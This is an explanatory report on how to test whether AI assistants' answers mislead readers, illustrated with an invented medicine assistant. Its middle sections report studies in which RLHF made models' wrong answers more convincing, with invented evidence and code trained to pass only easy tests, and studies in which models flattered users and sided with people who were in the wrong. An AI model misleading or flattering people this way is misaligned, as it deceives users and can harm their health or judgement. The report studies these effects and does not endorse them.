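The overall figure also depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose people behaved the same way with 1,000 answers, of which 850 were right. Those with explanations would make about 105 mistakes and those with passages about 164, so explanations would look better. But those with explanations would accept 89 wrong answers, compared with 29 for those with passages. The makers might prefer explanations, which are also quicker, for a medicine's launch date, but they should prefer passages for a dose.

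The experiment's design made explanations more likely to mislead. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was or wasn't correct. Participants therefore had some reason to believe the explanations, and they couldn't open the article to check them. An explanation that gives the case for and against an answer might mislead fewer people.

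Accuracy hardly differed between the groups for simple facts, such as where a study took place, but for lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting information. Since few chatbot users open sources, over-reliance in ordinary use may be higher than in any of the three groups.

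### Confident wording and long answers

Without sources to check, readers judge an answer partly by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. For multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For short answers, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Readers saw only the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

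The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. For GPT-3.5, people who thought they knew a subject well were not reliably better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. A tester can measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by readers' stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose readers are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 20 are right (50%). The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. In this experiment, the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63%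 of the time. Readers would probably overestimate a current model less on ordinary questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied wording and length. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. But the extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. If version B's answers are longer than version A's, readers may trust them more for that reason alone.

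Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

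A warning of uncertainty is more useful if it includes where to find the answer. For example, an assistant that answers questions about medicines could write "I'm not sure about this limit, so check the leaflet in the box". Its developers should base such warnings on a tested signal, such as agreement between repeated answers.

### Testing comprehension

Readers can only judge an answer they have understood. Some comprehension questions test whether readers remember a fact in the text, such as a limit of four Telvadin tablets in 24 hours. Others require readers to use that fact: "You took two tablets at 8 a.m. and two at noon. When can you take another?" The answer is 8 a.m. the next day, and someone who remembers the limit may still get it wrong.

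If readers can look back at the text, the test measures whether they can find and understand the information. If they can't, it also measures memory. Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing. With four options, a score of 70% means that about 60% of readers knew the answer, if the rest guessed at random:

(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

Delayed recall matters for a medicine because people may take the medicine days after reading about it. Suppose 80% of readers give the right limit immediately and 55% a week later, while 35% of a control group that read nothing about Telvadin get it right both times. The effect of reading has fallen from 45 percentage points to 20. Answering questions can strengthen memory, so the tester should have a separate group of readers answer for the first time after a week.

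The tester should score answers about what the text says against the text, and answers about what the reader believes against the facts. A reader who sees the false limit and answers "six" when asked what the text says has understood it, even though the limit is wrong.

### Showing readers answers that disagree

Contradictory answers lower a model's score on a consistency test, but seeing them may help readers. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. GPT-3.5 wrote the passages, with some editing. The correct passages named the United Kingdom, and the wrong ones named Germany.

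People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations, but scored about 0.13 higher on three comprehension questions. The gain was clear with two passages but not with three, perhaps because three took more effort to read. It is also less certain than the loss of trust, because average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. The gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct.

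The comprehension score also seems to have measured both understanding and accuracy, because people did worse on the question about the main answer when more of their passages were wrong. The fairest test of careful reading was a question about a detail that all the passages shared, and conflict between the passages had no clear effect on how well people answered it.

The researchers also counted how many people switched to the AI's answer after first giving a different one. They treated the majority answer as the AI's when three passages disagreed.

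| Results from Lee and colleagues | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All passages agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Two of three passages agreed | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

Disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Some people chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, though these qualities are poor evidence of which of two doses is correct.

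Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is not very accurate and one when it is right more than about 90% of the time. Version A of the medicine assistant gives contradictory advice about taking Telvadin with food. The contradiction might make readers more careful, but it doesn't help them work out which advice to follow, so it would be safer to use the leaflet to resolve it.

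### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people rate convincing wrong answers highly, this training could make errors harder to detect.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too long to read carefully in that time. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The researchers compared how often people accepted wrong outputs from the models before and after RLHF, using only questions that the model got wrong both times.

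| Wrong outputs that people accepted (Wen and colleagues) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, trained to pass the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Before training, a wrong argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the wrong arguments were more consistent, which made their errors harder to spot.

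Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the reading experiments (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted the ratings wasn't given the story. Training therefore couldn't reward answers for being correct, only arguments for sounding good.

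Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argued that their setup was realistic because training software commonly cuts long texts and human raters often don't have time to check long documents.

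The repeat is good evidence that the original setup prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It didn't include human judges, so the remaining errors may still have become more convincing. But there were fewer errors, so even if people accepted 70% of them, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. The programming result is less affected. About a third of its prompts were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

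Training may also change how true statements mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) scored assistants by the decisions evaluators made after using them, and reports that paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more harmful after RLHF. If the makers train version B on users' ratings, they should measure how often readers adopt its wrong answers before and after that training. They should also include true but misleading answers, such as "Telvadin contains no ibuprofen".

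### Reliance over several weeks

The experiment on supporting information took a single session of about 17 minutes, and the one on conflicting passages took a single session of about 7 minutes, so readers had little time to form habits or suffer from a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a month or more later, but they measured opinions, which faded. Continued use might instead strengthen a habit of trusting an assistant.

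Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, someone who asks it three questions a week has a 54% chance of getting no wrong answers in four weeks (0.95¹²). They may gradually stop checking, and then accept a wrong answer that they would have questioned in the first week.

To test this, the makers could have 1,000 people use the assistant for four weeks at its normal error rate. A random half would see a planted error in the first week, and the rest would see it in the fourth. If 50% accept the error in the first week and 60% in the fourth, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The planted error should be harmless, such as a wrong launch date, and the tester should correct it the same day. This would measure how checking habits change, though people may remain more careful about doses than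 about dates.

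## Ratings and simulated readers in place of experiments

An experiment with 1,000 people over several weeks is too slow and costly to repeat every time developers reword an answer. Evaluators use cheaper substitutes, such as readability formulas, users' votes, judge models, and language models that play survey participants. They need to know how well each substitute predicts an effect on real readers.

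### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is from features that a program can count. Two of the most widely used, Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, need only the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word, as *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) explains. The formulas are

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

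grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A higher reading ease means an easier text, and the grade level corresponds to a year of American schooling.

| Invented sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The maximum recommended daily dose for adults is four tablets." | 10 | 18 | 44 | 9.6 |
| "Adults can take at most four tablets a day." | 9 | 11 | 94 | 2.3 |
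| "Adults can take at most nine tablets a day." | 9 | 11 | 94 | 2.3 |
| "Day a tablets four most at take can adults." | 9 | 11 | 94 | 2.3 |

The second sentence is plainer than the first and scores better. But a version with a dangerous dose, or with its words jumbled, would score just as well. Developers also use these formulas to score text that language models write or simplify. A model can improve its score by leaving out a warning that contains long words, such as "anticoagulants". The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) advises caution because the results can be misleading.

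*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared old readability formulas, commercial systems and language models with readers' eye movements. The modern measures did not track reading times more closely than the old formulas did.

Judging readability formulas by comprehension tests is also problematic, the eye-tracking study argues, because the scores depend on how hard the questions are. According to *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026), Rudolf Flesch himself wrote in 1948 that children's answers to test questions were not the best criterion. The difficulty of the questions matters less when comparing two versions of an answer, because both groups of readers can get the same questions. Comprehension also matters for safety, because a patient who reads a dose quickly can still misunderstand it.

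### How votes become a ranking

Some evaluators show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn the votes into a ranking, they often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score. If two models have scores of s₁ and s₂, the chance that the first wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^((s₂ − s₁)/400))

and a program finds the scores that best fit all the votes. If version B of the invented medicine assistant beats version A in 60% of votes, B's lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. If a third assistant leads B by another 70 points, it should beat A 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

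Scoring models on a single scale lets evaluators rank many of them without comparing every pair, but it assumes that one scale can describe everyone's preferences. If people prefer model A's answers about doses and model B's about side effects, the ranking depends on how many questions of each kind they ask.

Votes can also rank models differently than benchmarks do. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first on an index of ten benchmarks in April 2026 but seventh in Text Arena, which ranks models by blind votes. Voters may notice qualities the benchmarks don't measure, or they may reward things unrelated to correctness.

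Raters may prefer a long answer because it seems more thorough, or one with headings and bullet points because it looks better organised. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them recognise right answers, so those readers could easily vote for a long wrong answer.

The tester can check for a bias toward longer answers by grouping the votes by how much the answers differ in length. Suppose B wins 600 of 1,000 votes against A. It wins 462 of the 700 in which its answer is much longer (66%), but only 138 of the 300 in which the answers are about equally long (46%). B's lead comes entirely from the comparisons in which its answer is much longer. Some of the extra text may be useful, so a pharmacist should read a sample before the tester dismisses the lead as a bias.

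### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People may also vote for an answer because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, it tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and usage. Other tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the researchers' term for excessive agreement or flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, completed the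 release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The thumbs-up ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But users' approval was misleading at least once, when OpenAI gave it more weight than the experts' doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good.

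### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much people liked flattering answers and how those answers affected them. They first tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

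They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model whose replies either approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

| Effect of approving replies compared with disapproving ones, on a scale of 1 to 7 (Cheng and colleagues) | Imagined quarrel, experiment 1 | Imagined quarrel, experiment 2 | Real quarrel |
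|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A tester who looked only at the last two rows would choose the flattering model. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but this didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

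The experiments did not include a neutral reply, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore combine any harm from flattery with any benefit from criticism. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. These limits affect how harmful flattery seems, but people's ratings were still a poor guide to its effects.

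A medicine assistant can flatter people too. Someone who writes "I take six Telvadin a day and feel fine, so that must be safe" may give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees. The tester should include such prompts and check whether the highly rated answers are also correct.

### Training models to sound warm

Developers who want higher ratings may train a model to sound friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how this affects accuracy. They took answers from real conversations, had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten answers.

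The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions with known answers than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on trivia, and 7.4 on average across four tests. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.

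The training process doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and maths, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

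In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, human-like tone made no clear difference to participants' judgement when the reply's position stayed the same. A friendly tone may therefore be harmless in itself, but training a model to adopt one can change what it says. Prompting a model to be warm affected accuracy less, and less consistently, than training it to be. Developers should repeat the fact-checks after changing an assistant's tone by either method.

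### Judge models as readers

A tester can also ask a judge model which of two texts is clearer or more persuasive. Besides making the usual errors of judge models, the judge is estimating a reaction it doesn't have. The eye-tracking results give reason to doubt its judgments of clarity, since language models were among the measures that did no better than the old formulas.

The evidence is better for persuasion, but it comes from a model trained on measured changes in people's opinions. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using such a model to choose replies made chatbots more persuasive. That doesn't show that a judge model without this training could do the same if simply asked to.

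Even a judge that predicted people's ratings perfectly could fail to measure what they understood. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, people rated the final texts as more credible than the originals but remembered less of them.

The tester can check a judge against texts whose effects are already known, but five texts are too few to rely on. Suppose experiments have measured how much each of five warnings about ulcers changes readers' beliefs, and the judge ranks them correctly except that it swaps the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. The rank correlation is 0.8, but a random order would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

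### Simulated participants

In a simulated experiment, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person, a text and a survey question, and the model answers as that person might. The researcher repeats this for many invented people, using a control text for some of them, and compares the groups' average answers.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. But Bickley, an economist who discusses the version published in *Nature*, points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because predictions of 10, 6 and 2 points correlate perfectly with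 real effects of 5, 3 and 1.

Such an error could leave a later experiment with too few readers. With the standard deviation of 25 used earlier, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 98 readers per group. If the real effect is 5 points, an experiment of that size has only a 29% chance of detecting it.

Simulations are also less reliable for interactions, which are effects that differ between groups of people or depend on a second factor. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. A simulation might therefore rank two warnings correctly for patients in general but miss that one of them confuses older patients.

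### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Researchers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with those of real people. This can be misleading, because an effect is a difference between two groups, and a simulation whose answers are close to real ones can still get that difference wrong.

| Invented example: average belief, 0 to 100 | Control text | Warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
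| Real readers | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Simulation 1 | 57 | 67 | 10 |
| Simulation 2 | 45 | 49 | 4 |

Simulation 1 is closer to the real answers in both groups, but only Simulation 2 gets the effect right.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same problem in real data. They used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers matched people's real answers almost as closely as the predictions of simple regressions did. But the models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Showing the models examples from similar people made individual answers more realistic but made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 cases.

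The models were worst at simulating actions. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11), while in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39. Simulated patients who believe a warning may likewise follow it more often than real patients would.

Training on past experiments may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from 210 experiments. In new studies, the distribution of its answers matched that of people's answers 26% better than before the training. However, this measures how realistic the answers are, and Li and Ji's results are a reason to check the effects separately.

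### Results the model may already have seen

A model may seem to predict an experiment because its training data included the published result. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies that were not public when its training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of its success.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used only studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended, and gave the models no web search. When she asked them to report any results they recognised, they reported none from the studies she kept. They did recognise some from studies she had excluded because of earlier publicity.

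Vivalt gave each model the researchers' plan and asked it to forecast the effect directly, without simulating participants. Across 862 forecasts from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 1.3 points on the scale used here. A few errors were much larger. The root-mean-square error, which gives these more weight, was about 3.6 points, compared with 5 points for a forecaster who always predicted no effect. The forecasts were clearly useful, but a 3.6-point error is large for someone trying to establish a 5-point effect.

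### When a substitute will do

Substitutes are most useful for choosing which drafts to test with real readers. Suppose the makers of the medicine assistant have ten drafts of a warning about ulcers. Testing them all against a control text, with 392 readers per group, would take 4,312 people. Instead, the makers could have a model rank the drafts, then test the top two and the bottom one against the control text with 1,568 people. If the bottom draft does as well as the top two, the ranking was of little use and the other seven drafts are worth reconsidering.

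Ratings or simulated readers alone can't support a claim that an answer changes what readers believe or do, unless their predictions have matched measured effects for similar texts, readers and outcomes. Checking predictions about climate opinions, for example, wouldn't be enough to validate predictions about what patients believe about doses, and checking those beliefs wouldn't be enough to validate predictions about how many tablets they take. If the predicted effects are consistently twice as large as the measured ones, the tester can halve them, but should then test the correction on different texts. The tester should also repeat the check when the model that makes the predictions changes.

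Simulated answers can also reduce the number of real people an experiment needs. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study ways to combine them with human data to get more precise results. For instance, a model could predict each reader's answer from what the reader reported beforehand. If those predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real answers, adjusting for them reduces the number of readers needed per group from 392 to 294. Poor predictions would reduce that number by less, but they wouldn't make a useless warning look effective, because a computer still assigns real people to each text at random.
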